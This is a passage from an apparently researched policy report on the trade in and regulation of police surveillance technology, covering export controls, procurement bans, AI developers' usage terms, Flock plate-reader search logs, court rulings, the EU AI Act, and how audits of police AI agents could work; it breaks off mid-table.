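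These cases concern phones rather than camera platforms, but the customers overlap. Bulgaria's exports between 2020 and 2023 also went to Uganda, Serbia, Côte d'Ivoire and Mongolia, all of which have bought Chinese camera systems. Some of these governments may therefore have both a Chinese platform for watching the streets and European equipment for intercepting phones. Given what phone interception contributed in Uganda, the European equipment could be more dangerous to an individual opponent.

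A Swedish case illustrates the design test. MSAB sells tools that bypass phone locks and extract messages and location history. Trade data show exports to India in each year from 2023. The Swedish licensing authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may fall outside the definition because their makers did not design them specially for covert surveillance. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that Indian police had misused the tools. If tools for breaking into phones can fall outside the definition, software that searches visible street cameras probably would too.

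The Commission has begun to evaluate the whole regulation (European Commission, 2026), and a public consultation was due to close on 15 October (MLex, *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls*, 2026). Human Rights Watch wants governments to publish the exporter, the end user, the value and the decision for every application. Publishing these details would let outsiders check individual decisions, but to bring camera platforms under the rules, the EU would have to change the definition, for example by dropping the word "covert" for systems that identify people by their faces.

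### The objection that China is outside

The broadest attempt at cooperation is the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched in December 2021. Its code of conduct, published in March 2023, commits governments to consider human rights when they license surveillance technology and to share information about threats. The code is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. About two dozen governments have endorsed it, but China has not.

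The main objection to Western controls is that, if China is the largest seller and has not joined them, a buyer refused by Germany or the United States may just order from a Chinese firm. The usual reply is that Chinese firms made only 250 of the 1,636 deals that Beraja and colleagues recorded, about 15%, so other governments could regulate most of the trade.

The 15% figure is too low for this purpose because it includes sales to stable democracies, which controls would rarely block. Among autocracies and weak democracies, the average country made 8.5 purchases, 2.2 of them from China. China therefore made about 26% of these sales, or 22% for smart city deals alone. Other suppliers made roughly three quarters, but some of them are in countries without comparable rules, and many of the deals were probably harmless.

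The effect of export controls depends more on how many buyers would replace a refused Western product with a Chinese one. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every non-Chinese supplier stopped selling to these countries. If buyers replaced half of the lost purchases with Chinese ones, the average country's total would fall from 8.5 to about 5.4. If they replaced nine in ten, it would fall only to about 7.9. Nobody has measured the replacement rate. It is probably high for complete camera platforms, because Chinese companies offer the whole package, often with a cheap loan. It may be lower for specialised software. Serbia, for example, bought Swedish forensic software even though Huawei was already a supplier.

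Even if other suppliers replace most blocked sales, a government may reasonably refuse to let its own companies take part in repression, whether or not the control reduces surveillance. If it also wants fewer people tracked, it needs cooperation among suppliers. Beraja and colleagues suggest regulating trade in surveillance AI like trade in other products with global externalities, meaning harm to people outside the sale. China has little reason to join such an arrangement, since its own police are among the largest customers.

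### Models that anyone can download

Language models weaken these controls further because export controls apply to transactions. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a police force can download them, leaving officials no sale, shipment or customer to examine. Nobody can recall the copies, and American export rules generally do not cover software published for everyone. Restricting American models would also leave Chinese ones available, including two of the small open models that VESSI tested on surveillance footage.

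The 2024 American proposal would have missed many of these tools even if companies sold them. Its software control covers programs specially designed to match faces, voices or fingerprints. A general vision-language model is not designed for that, and it can search for people by their clothing, such as "woman in a red hat". Police could use such searches to trace someone across a city without any software on the list. A rule that covered the function, such as following one person across many cameras, would be harder to avoid but also harder to write, because shops and airports use similar software.

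Chips are physical, so governments can control them more easily. The effect of these controls depends on how much video police want to analyse. In the earlier example, a model that reads one frame from each of 100,000 cameras every ten seconds has to process about 3 million tokens a second. Assuming one advanced chip handles 10,000 tokens a second, the city would need 300 chips, or about 38 eight-chip servers. At the same rate, Kampala's first 3,233 cameras would need ten chips, and China's estimated 700 million cameras would need about 2.1 million.

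Controls on advanced chips could therefore limit how much of its camera network China analyses with large models, but they would barely affect an importing city. Officials would struggle to notice a shipment of ten chips, and a police force could rent that much computing from a cloud company. Small detectors in the cameras would further reduce the number of chips needed. A platform's oldest functions, face matching and number plate searches, need far less computing than language models, so chip controls would not affect them.

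Controls on support would better match the help that suppliers have given police. In Uganda, Huawei technicians reportedly helped officers access messages that they had not been able to reach with spyware alone. Under the second part of the American proposal, an American engineer would have needed a licence to give that kind of help to a police unit on the department's list. The rule would not have covered Huawei's Chinese employees, and it would have applied to the Ugandan unit only if the department had already listed it.

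A licence could also cover updates and maintenance, and expire after a few years. The supplier would then have to reapply once officials could see how the police had used the system, which would address the timing problem in end-use controls. A police force that depends on its supplier would have a reason to avoid abuses, though older software would usually keep working without updates. None of the American or European rules described here includes such a condition for camera platforms. Refusing updates would also put the people in police records at risk, because criminals and foreign spies can break into an unpatched system more easily.

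## Procurement rules

Buyers can also set conditions on a platform, and these can apply for years after the sale, which export licences rarely do. Supplier rules bar equipment from particular companies, while use rules limit what police may do with a system, whoever made it. National governments have mostly written supplier rules. The best-known use rules come from American cities and AI companies.

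### Bans on Chinese suppliers

The main American purchasing ban is section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act. It stops federal agencies from buying any system in which equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision or Dahua is a substantial or essential component. It also applies to contractors and recipients of federal grants and loans, according to *What is Section 889?*, a guide from the defence industry association NDIA. *Agencies Release Interim Final Rule Implementing First Phase of 2019 NDAA*, by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the ban is general for Huawei and ZTE but limited to public safety and surveillance uses for the other three. A later rule, summarised by the US Department of Defense, also bars agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment themselves, so a builder with Dahua cameras over its own car park could lose federal work.

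The spending ban doesn't cover cameras that a city police force buys from its own budget, but a second rule restricts its suppliers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve electronic equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that it treats as a security risk. It stopped approving new models from the listed makers in 2022. In June 2026, the FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026) ended imports and sales of their older models too. For makers listed only for security uses, such as Hikvision, the ban depends on the customer, so a dealer may still sell an older Hikvision camera to a restaurant but not to a police station. The ban on sales for guarding critical infrastructure is on hold because a court threw out the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure"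 in 2024.

The FCC's notice does not affect cameras already in use, so American police can keep the ones they have. Britain and Australia went further, but only for government property. In November 2022 British ministers told departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if they came from companies subject to China's intelligence law, and later promised to remove those already there. In early 2023 Australia's defence ministry agreed to remove Chinese cameras, after an opposition senator's audit found more than 900 Hikvision and Dahua devices across government.

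All these rules address the risk that someone outside the buyer's government will misuse the equipment. An FCC statement from October 2025 describes devices that could let the Chinese Communist Party watch Americans or disrupt their networks. That is a reasonable concern for an embassy or an army base. But repression usually comes from the system's legitimate operator, and replacing every Hikvision camera in a city with a Swedish one would leave the watch list, the stored routes and the officers unchanged. Moscow's police used Russian and Belarusian software to detain activists on a watch list. A supplier ban could have helped in Uganda only by keeping out Huawei's technicians, and another company's engineers might have provided the same assistance.

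### Votes before purchase

Since 2016 about two dozen American cities and counties, including Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco, have passed ordinances that require the police to publish a use policy for surveillance equipment and get the elected council's approval before they buy it. New York City's law is weaker because the council does not vote on the policies, though the police must publish them and take public comments.

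Oakland's ordinance also requires approval when the police want to use existing equipment for a new purpose. This deals with repurposing better than an export control, under which officials examine the purpose when the contract is signed. A council that approved cameras for burglaries would have to vote again before police used them at demonstrations. It is less clear that a software update would require a vote. If a supplier added text-based video search to already approved cameras, the police could argue that the purpose was still solving crimes.

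Nobody appears to have published a count of how often councils refuse or amend these requests, so the evidence is a handful of cases. San Francisco's supervisors approved live police access to private cameras in 2022, but only for a 15-month trial. San Diego's council approved a network of streetlight cameras and plate readers in 2023, although the city's own privacy board had voted against it. These cases suggest that councils more often attach conditions than refuse, but reporters cover disputed votes rather than routine ones. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because police may drop or soften a proposal they expect to lose. A useful study would follow every proposal from its first draft and record the changes made before the vote as well as the result.

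### AI developers' terms of use

A company that sells a language model can set its own rules for how customers use it. The usage policy of Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, has barred customers from using them to track people's physical location without consent. American law enforcement agencies complained that the policy got in their way, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. As written, the ban would cover much of the van search described earlier, since the detective wants to know where the driver went.

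Enforcement of usage terms depends on what the developer can see. OpenAI could ban accounts that worked on surveillance tools because it had access to what their users typed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms with the US defence department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the department used the model. Developers have even less control over a police force that downloads an open model.

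The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, nevertheless objected to the terms. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic accepted most of the changes but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth replied that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. In late February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

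Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws:

- On 27 August the California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could reach into the model after delivery.
- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in a case under a 2018 procurement security law, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work that the department considered permitted, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported.

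The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The case is unusual because the government used a rule about supplier risk to exclude a company largely over the company's limits on how its product could be used.

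Neither court questioned the department's freedom to buy from someone else, so a developer's terms restrain a government only if the government needs that developer or if rivals insist on the same terms. OpenAI says its agreement with the department also prohibits domestic mass surveillance. According to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the department already "reflects" the company's principles "in law and policy". If the prohibition goes no further than existing law, it adds little. American police already maintain that they can search lawfully collected camera and license plate records without a court order, so a contract for "any lawful use" would permit a lot of tracking.

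### The Safe Philippines Project

The Philippine contract is an example of how these rules work when a government buys a whole platform. In November 2018, during a state visit by Xi Jinping, the interior ministry signed a contract with the state-owned China International Telecommunication Construction Corporation (CITCC), and Huawei was to supply the equipment. The first phase would put 12,000 cameras in Metro Manila and Davao City within 30 months, according to BRI Monitor (2022). That phase cost 20.3 billion pesos, about $397 million.

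That is about $33,000 per camera, so most of the money must have paid for other things, such as the command centres, the police communications network and the software. A smaller system that opened in Metro Manila in 2023 cost about $5.5 million for just over 400 cameras and a command centre, or less than $14,000 per camera, based on figures in Biometric Update's *Philippines unveils new CCTV system command center, plans facial recognition procurement*. The national project also linked fire, prison and emergency services, so the two are not equivalent, but the gap is large enough that a legislature would want a cost breakdown.

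Senator Ralph Recto said the economic planning agency could not provide any documents on the project's appraisal. He also objected that nobody had consulted the public and that the loan tied the country to Chinese suppliers, according to the Philippine Senate's *Senate budget provision blocks payment for Chinese CCTV project* (2019). The Chinese embassy had sent a short list of recommended bidders before the ministry finished its budget. The list included a consortium of Huawei and CETC, the military contractor whose subsidiaries built the Xinjiang police platform. Recto said he supported a modern emergency system but not one approved in haste.

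The Senate's remedy did not match Recto's complaints. It added a clause to the 2019 budget that barred spending on public video surveillance from suppliers "considered as serious risks to national security or interest" or involved in hacking cases. Because the clause restricted only suppliers, it would have allowed the same cameras, with the same face recognition and no limit on storage, from a less controversial company. President Rodrigo Duterte vetoed it in April 2019, saying it limited his power to make foreign loan agreements, according to BusinessMirror's *Duterte vetoes budget restriction on funding* (2019). Recto had identified the weak point in parliament's control. Once the executive signs a loan, the repayments join the national debt, and the budget covers them automatically without a vote on the cameras.

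Ordinary administrative checks delayed the project more than the senators did. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer's credit* describes the steps. The planning agency required a radio frequency permit and signed agreements with each local government, and it did not certify that the ministry had met its conditions until August 2020. Only 16 of the 18 local governments had signed. Davao, where Duterte had been mayor, was one of the two left out. In June 2021 China Eximbank agreed to lend $275.9 million (AidData's title transposes two digits) over 20 years at 2% interest, about 70% of the original contract price. Installation alone would have taken two and a half years, and Duterte's term ended a year after the loan was agreed.

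The ministry gave up on the project in late 2021 because the funds had not arrived, and announced this the following May, according to the Inquirer's *DILG exec urges next admin to pursue CCTV project for PH* (2022). The official who announced it still recommended the project to the next government. AidData lists the loan as active because it found no record of a cancellation. However, the loan is not among the eight Chinese loans in DEPDev's *List of Active Project Loans in 2023 with Financials* (2024), an official Philippine list, so it was probably cancelled or never took effect. A count of signed contracts would still include the Philippines among the buyers.

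The police acquired similar abilities anyway. By July 2026 the national police were expanding their use of face recognition to find fugitives, according to the Daily Tribune's *PNP deploys facial recognition; boosts ASEANAPOL ties* (2026). Ending the contract removed Huawei's platform but set no rules for later systems.

### Malta's terms

Malta began a similar project with Huawei, and the state set up a company, Safe City Malta, to run it. In 2018 the government announced cameras with face recognition for Paceville, a nightlife district, and Marsa. After privacy experts criticised the plan, the company's head, Joseph Cuschieri, said the company would not use face recognition, although the technology included it. He said its use would need clearance from national and EU privacy regulators, according to MaltaToday's *Rollback on facial recognition CCTV*.

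Officials in both countries emphasised keeping the supplier away from the data. The Philippine interior minister, Eduardo Año, promised that "there will be no Chinese technician" and that the ministry would pay for its own firewalls. In Malta, the news site Lovin Malta reported that Huawei would design the technology but was not believed to have any access to the data. These public assurances are weaker than contract terms with a penalty.

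Another gap in Malta's arrangement was responsibility for personal data. The state company was only to provide the technology, and some other body would carry out the surveillance, according to a letter published as MaltaToday's *Safe City operation*. An opposition candidate therefore asked who the data controller was, meaning the body that decides how and why personal data is used and answers for it under EU law. He also asked for the project's legal basis and impact assessment, as MaltaToday's *Brussels reply on Safe City suggests facial recognition CCTV impossible* reported. If there is no controller when the equipment arrives, residents have nobody to complain to.

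Malta's project ended when the Huawei contract expired, and the government said it would dissolve the company, according to MaltaToday's *Maltese government ditches controversial Huawei ‘Safe City’ CCTV company*. It may not have ended completely, since Biometric Update's *Discredited biometric surveillance project in Malta closed, but is it?* noted that contracts had been renewed. Still, privacy law had changed the plan for the system before it was in use. The Philippine dispute was mostly about Huawei and never produced a comparable limit on face recognition.

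### Clauses that matter

A buyer can limit how long video is kept by ordering less storage. If each of 12,000 cameras produces 4 megabits a second, the network fills about 520 terabytes a day, and 30 days of video needs about 15,600 terabytes. A ministry that buys only that much storage has to overwrite older footage. Number plate records are too small for this to work. Ten million plate readings a day, at 100 bytes each, take up one gigabyte, so ten years of them would fit on one ordinary disk. The contract therefore has to require the software to delete plate and face records automatically, and the supplier has to demonstrate that it does so, including from backups.

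An audit log is much easier to specify before purchase than to add later. The contract should require the system to record every search, every change to a watch list and every standing instruction to an AI agent, with the officer's name and reason, in a form that officers cannot edit. A log that records only log-ins would not show whom officers had searched for.

Supplier access needs limits on tasks as well as data, to prevent favours like the one Huawei's technicians allegedly did for the police in Uganda. A contract could name the engineers, restrict them to listed repairs, log each remote connection and make help with investigations a breach. A total ban on access would rule out help in emergencies such as Ecuador's 2016 earthquake, after which the country relied on the supplier's staff to restore communications.

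Acceptance tests determine when the supplier gets paid. The Philippine targets of 15% less crime and 25% better response would have made poor acceptance tests. Tupas (2022), in *DILG scraps P20 billion Safe Philippine project*, reports the second target as response time, while AidData reports it as the response rate, which could mean answering more calls rather than arriving sooner. The crime target was also slightly above the average reduction of about 13% in Piza's review. Crime changes for many reasons, so a fall in crime would not have shown how much the cameras contributed. Suppose the ministry had installed cameras in eight of the 16 areas first. If monthly crimes then fell from 1,000 to 850 there and from 1,000 to 900 in the other eight, the supplier could claim to have met the target, although the cameras accounted for a fall of only about 5%.

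Accuracy is easier to test. To show with 95% confidence that face recognition wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 people, a police force needs to scan about 30,000 passers-by without a false alert, which it could do within hours at a busy train station. The force could measure how often the system misses people on the watchlist by adding known people to the list, as the College of Policing suggests.

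Exit costs determine whether a city can renegotiate any other clause. If changing systems costs *S* and the next contract lasts *T* years, the current supplier can charge up to *S*/*T* a year more than a rival before the city gains by leaving. If switching costs $10 million and the contract lasts five years, that is $2 million a year. If the contract guaranteed cameras that work with other companies' software and an export of all records in an open format, the switching cost might fall to $4 million and the premium to $800,000. According to Lovin Malta, Malta's tourism minister said that Huawei would no longer be the only designer of the technology, a change that would have had a similar effect. A loan does not change this calculation, since the government must repay it either way, but a minister may find it embarrassing to replace a system that the country will be paying for until the 2040s.

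### Who would enforce them

A contract with a repressive government could include any of these clauses, but whether anyone enforces them depends on who is harmed by a breach.

| Clause | Who mainly benefits | Likely enforcer where courts and parliament are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Storage limits | People whom the system records | Probably nobody |
| Access logs | People whom the system records, and police chiefs who distrust their officers | Senior police, for their own purposes |
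| Supplier access | The buying government | Its security services |
| Acceptance tests | The treasury | The official who releases payments |
| Exit costs | Later governments and taxpayers | A finance ministry, if it is involved early |

Even an autocratic government has reason to enforce contract terms that keep foreign engineers out of its files and let it refuse payment for cameras that do not work. But neither the government nor the vendor loses anything when police keep license plate records for ten years, and the people in those records cannot sue over a contract they did not sign. The clauses that protect residents therefore most need an outside enforcer.

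In the Philippine case, the planning agency could withhold approval and the mayors could decline to sign, so both had influence before any money was paid. Parliament had much less once the president had used his veto. Where no domestic body has such a power, a lender could pay in instalments and release each one only after an independent engineer had confirmed that the system deletes old records. But the lender's influence would end with the last payment, and a government that disliked the condition could look for a lender that did not impose it.

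## Audits, legal limits and court rulings

Residents need outside enforcers, who can be auditors, judges or regulators. These enforcers have to know how officers use the system, and their main source is the audit log, which records each search and the officer's stated reason. The log can serve as a remedy if someone reads it and punishes misuse, and as evidence if outsiders obtain a copy. In the United States, it has worked much better as evidence than as a remedy.

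### New York's disclosure law

New York's disclosure law, the POST Act of 2020, requires the police to publish "impact and use policies". It also requires the inspector general for the police, an office in the city's Department of Investigation, to audit those policies every year.

At first the police wrote policies for broad groups of tools, such as "situational awareness cameras" (City & State, 2023). In November 2022 the inspector general (OIG-NYPD) objected that each technology needed its own policy. The police maintained that new tools were only "enhancements" of ones they had already covered (City & State, 2024). In 2023 they introduced five more, including a robot dog and a fingerprint-checking app, without writing a new policy for any. The inspector general accepted that four of the five extended existing tools, but found that the police had still left out required details. The office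 also warned that grouping technologies could shield individual ones from scrutiny. The risk is probably greater for software than for robots, because a department can add a new kind of search to its cameras without installing anything that residents would notice.

The New York City Council tightened the POST Act in 2025. Its *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package* (2025) lists the new duties, which include naming every outside body that receives surveillance data and auditing the use of face recognition. In February 2026 the police rewrote all their policies. The New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report* (2026) then listed as "implemented" three recommendations from 2022 that the police had previously rejected. The police made these changes more than three years after the audits had identified the problem, and only after the council had changed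 the law.

The recommendations that remain open mostly concern use rather than paperwork:

- The police have agreed to record each time they give surveillance data to an outside agency, and to audit their face recognition searches, but had finished neither by this spring.
- They rejected a proposal to monitor whether officers use each technology as its policy describes.
- They also refused to hide overdue entries in the gang database from searches through the Domain Awareness System. An officer can therefore still see that someone is listed as a gang member when nobody has reviewed the entry on time.
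- They still formally reject a request for the data access and retention terms in suppliers' contracts, although a local law published by the New York City Council now obliges them to hand over the terms of new contracts every six months.

The yearly audit examines the policies. It could find all of them complete in a year when officers misused the system hundreds of times.

Outsiders have had trouble obtaining police records. The privacy group S.T.O.P. filed 13 public records requests in 2023 and 2024, on subjects including the Domain Awareness System. By October 2026, the police faced a possible contempt of court finding for failing to comply (Pinto, 2026, *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records*).

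Two residents with a police camera outside their bedroom are among the plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit against the whole system (The Intercept, 2025). The city wants the court to dismiss the case. It argues that nobody suffers a constitutional injury unless an officer actually searches for them, according to a summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, which supports the plaintiffs (*Wridt v. City of New York*, 2026). If the court agrees, a resident would need the search log, which the police hold, to bring a case. Glukhin faced a similar obstacle in Russia, where the police kept no record of using face recognition.

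### What the Flock logs revealed

Flock Safety's plate readers produced far more evidence of use because of how its customers share data. An officer in one town can search cameras in thousands of others. The system prompts the officer for a reason, and the search appears in the log of every town whose cameras it covered. One small police department's log can therefore show how officers across the country use the system.

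The department in Danville, Illinois, released its log under a public records law. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* found more than 4,000 searches by state and local police that had a possible connection to immigration enforcement. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE" (the federal immigration police). ICE had no contract with Flock and got the data by asking local officers. The log covered June 2024 to May 2025, according to Reason, which also reported that Illinois law forbids the use of plate reader data for immigration enforcement. Some of the searches may have concerned ordinary crimes by immigrants, since a one-word reason does not distinguish these from immigration enforcement.

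The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, later obtained records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies. Briefly's *EFF's Investigations Expose Flock Safety's Surveillance Abuses* reports that hundreds of these concerned political demonstrations. That is fewer than one in 10,000, and some may have followed a crime at a protest. According to Techdirt, the records also show that more than 80 agencies used stereotyped terms for Romani people in searches, often without naming a suspected crime.

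In the best-known single search, in May 2025, a Texas sheriff's office checked 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who it said had ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death. The search log is not evidence for either his account or his critics' suspicion, because it records what an officer typed, not what the officer intended to do next.

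Counts of improper searches based on officers' stated reasons are minimums. A letter quoted in *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network* points out that officers with an improper purpose are unlikely to enter it as their reason. It adds that more than 14% of 11.4 million searches gave only the word "investigation", so nobody can assess about 1.6 million searches from the log. Sania and colleagues call such checks "symbolic safeguards", procedures that exist but do not constrain anyone.

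Some misuse can be detected even when an officer doesn't give an honest reason for a search. A police officer in Orange City, Florida, looked up his ex-girlfriend's license plate at least 69 times in 2024, her mother's at least 24 times and her father's at least 15, according to another Techdirt article. A colleague noticed the searches while the two sat in their patrol cars. Software that flagged repeated searches for one plate would also have detected them.

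### What Flock changed

Flock paused its pilot projects with federal agencies in 2025, after reports that the border agency CBP had been searching its network directly. Its chief executive admitted that the company had not set separate permissions for federal users, and said it would mark federal users so that local police could decide whether to share with them (*CBP Quietly Used Flock's Camera System for Nationwide Vehicle Tracking*). Some local police had chosen to give federal agencies access. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) examines records from 31 agencies in Washington State and concludes that at least eight local agencies appeared to have shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol.

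Marking federal accounts does not stop a local officer from running a search on behalf of a federal colleague. In January 2026, Florida's wildlife officers were still searching more than 5,000 Flock networks at a time on behalf of ICE, according to 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. The officers entered clear, specific reasons, so the log worked as intended, but it did not stop the searches.

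Since 11 December 2025, Flock's network log, which shows a town other agencies' searches, has left out officers' names and the plates they looked up. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, published by the campaign site HaveIBeenFlocked, quotes a reply in which police said the change was meant to protect officers and active investigations. The concern is legitimate, since a suspect could learn from a published log that police are looking for his car. But a town can no longer see that one outside officer has searched for the same plate 69 times. Flock could solve both problems by replacing each name and plate with a code that stays the same from search to search.

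Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian audits, software that looks for unusual searches, and a public website, but none of these measures covers the thousands of outside agencies that search its cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026). A town that distrusts those agencies can stop sharing or give up the cameras. Tokson's *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) reports that more than 80 cities have cancelled plate reader contracts or declined to renew them.

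### How much a random sample can find

An auditor can't check 12 million searches against the police files behind them, so they have to take a sample. If a share *p* of all searches is improper and the auditor draws *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one improper search is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1%, the chance reaches 95% at 299 searches. The size of the log hardly matters, so about 300 searches are enough for a small town or the whole country. If checking each search against its case file takes 20 minutes, the audit takes about 100 hours.

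The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every improper search they review. If officers hide four out of five improper searches by giving false reasons, the auditor can recognise only 0.2% of the log as improper.

| Improper searches | Share the auditor can recognise | Chance of finding one in 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | One in five | 45% | 1,497 |
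| 0.1% | All | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1% | None | 0% | No sample is large enough |

Missing entries have the same effect as false reasons. An officer who uses a colleague's log-in leaves a misleading record, and one who asks a friend in another force to search leaves no record in their own department.

Sampling is also a poor way to catch a single officer who misuses the system. Suppose the Florida officer's 69 searches for his ex-girlfriend were in a log of 100,000. A sample of 300 would include at least one of them only about 19% of the time. A rule that lists every plate searched more than ten times by the same officer would find them at once, provided the log records both the plate and the officer.

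An auditor should therefore combine the two methods. Software can check every entry for odd patterns. At the language-model price assumed earlier and 50 tokens an entry, reading the reasons for all 12 million searches would cost about $30. People can then compare a random sample with case files, where a false reason is harder to hide. If an officer typed "stolen car", for example, the files should include a report of a stolen car.

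### American courts and the warrant question

Audits review searches after they happen, while a warrant requirement would make officers justify a search to a judge beforehand. American courts disagree about whether the Constitution requires a warrant for plate readers. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, but judges have long held that drivers on public roads have little claim to privacy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police need a warrant to search phone location histories. The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target* reports that some legal scholars expect the ruling to affect plate readers too.

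Four lower-court decisions from this year show the split:

- In January a federal court in Virginia upheld Norfolk's network, holding that it did not amount to a "search" at all. Parsi (2026), in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, criticises the decision.
- In October a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, threw out evidence from a deputy who had looked up a car apparently because it had a California plate. The search returned a month of data, with more than 50 sightings in several states.
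- Also in October, a California state court dismissed a challenge to San Jose's nearly 500 cameras. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, write that the plaintiffs, whom their organisation represents, will appeal.
- In November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, declined to follow Hill and let the evidence stand, as Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reported.

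Tokson argued before the Alabama decision that recent cases suggest plate readers are unconstitutional. Police won three of these four cases, but the four are not a complete list.

The judges disagree mainly about whether to consider sightings separately or together. Lewis treated each sighting as a "snapshot" of a car at one moment on a public road, and said that the court could not speculate about what Flock might be able to do in future. Hill considered what the sightings reveal in combination. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, far from continuous tracking, but it may be enough to show where someone lives, works and worships. Lewis's reasoning gets weaker as police add cameras, so a later court could accept it and still decide differently about a denser network.

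Even Hill's ruling has a limited reach, because excluding evidence helps defendants but not, for example, a woman whose ex-boyfriend tracks her car. Civil cases could help such people. In June 2026 drivers in Westchester County, New York, sued over a police system of at least 575 cameras that keeps records for two years or more and gives over 50 outside agencies access. The complaint, summarised in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Umemoto v. Westchester County Police Department* (2026), alleges that no elected body authorised the system.

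In August, Flock proposed its own reforms. The Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing over plate readers, objected that none of them mentions a warrant.

### Britain after Bridges

The leading British case, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), was about the quality of the rules. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force for using live face recognition near him in Cardiff, once in a shopping street and once at a protest. The Court of Appeal found for him on three grounds:

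- The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watch list and where to use the cameras, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law".
- The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient, because it wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe the right to private life.
- The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, which the equality duty on public bodies required. The judges did not find that it was biased.

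Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges held that the effect on him was slight and that it did not become weightier because the cameras had also scanned many other people. City residents usually complain of the opposite, that mass surveillance is worse because it affects so many people. The ruling left police free to continue once they had better rules and had tested the software, and South Wales Police later resumed live face recognition. Mansfield's 2023 tests for the British police were the kind of check on bias that the judges had found missing.

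Britain still had no law specifically on police face recognition in December 2025, when the Home Office opened a consultation on one. Forces have relied on their general powers and on human rights, equality and data protection law. College of Policing guidance tells them to have a senior officer authorise each deployment, to set criteria for the watch list and to tell the public. Sania and colleagues call this a patchwork of recommendations that leaves operators wide discretion. They rely partly on a University of Essex review of London's trials from before the *Bridges* ruling, so they may understate how much practice has improved since.

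London's police almost immediately delete the face data of people who do not match a watchlist. This protects passers-by, but it also prevents auditors from checking later for matches the system missed.

### The European Union's AI Act

Unlike Britain, the European Union specifically bans police from using real-time face recognition in public places. The ban, which took effect under the AI Act in February 2025, has three exceptions. Police may use the technology to look for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

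An exception applies only if the country has passed a law permitting it. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. A Moscow-style list of people fined for attending rallies would not qualify for an exception.

The ban covers much less than a platform can do. Number plates are not biometric data, and a search for "woman in a red hat" probably falls outside the ban too, because it looks for clothing rather than identifying a person by bodily features. The Act allows searches of recorded footage by face under looser conditions. Police can therefore identify a crowd from recordings after a protest, which is how Moscow's police caught most of the protesters in the court files. The Act also excludes systems used only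 for national security.

Searches of recorded faces fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, the rules that matter most for audits. These systems must log events automatically. For face identification, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the images that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the December 2027 deadline, European police can search recorded faces without keeping these logs, unless national law requires them.

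### Auditing a language-model agent

Search logs are designed for queries typed by a person. When an officer asks an agent to find a van, the agent may run hundreds of searches in several databases. An auditor would learn very little from a log that lists only the officer's name and "investigation" beside each search, and would need a fuller record.

| What the system stores | What an auditor could check |
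|---|---|
| The officer's full instruction, and any standing instructions | Whether the purpose was lawful, and whether the officer asked for race, religion or politics |
| Each step and each tool call, with the query and the result | Which records the agent opened, and whether it went beyond the request |
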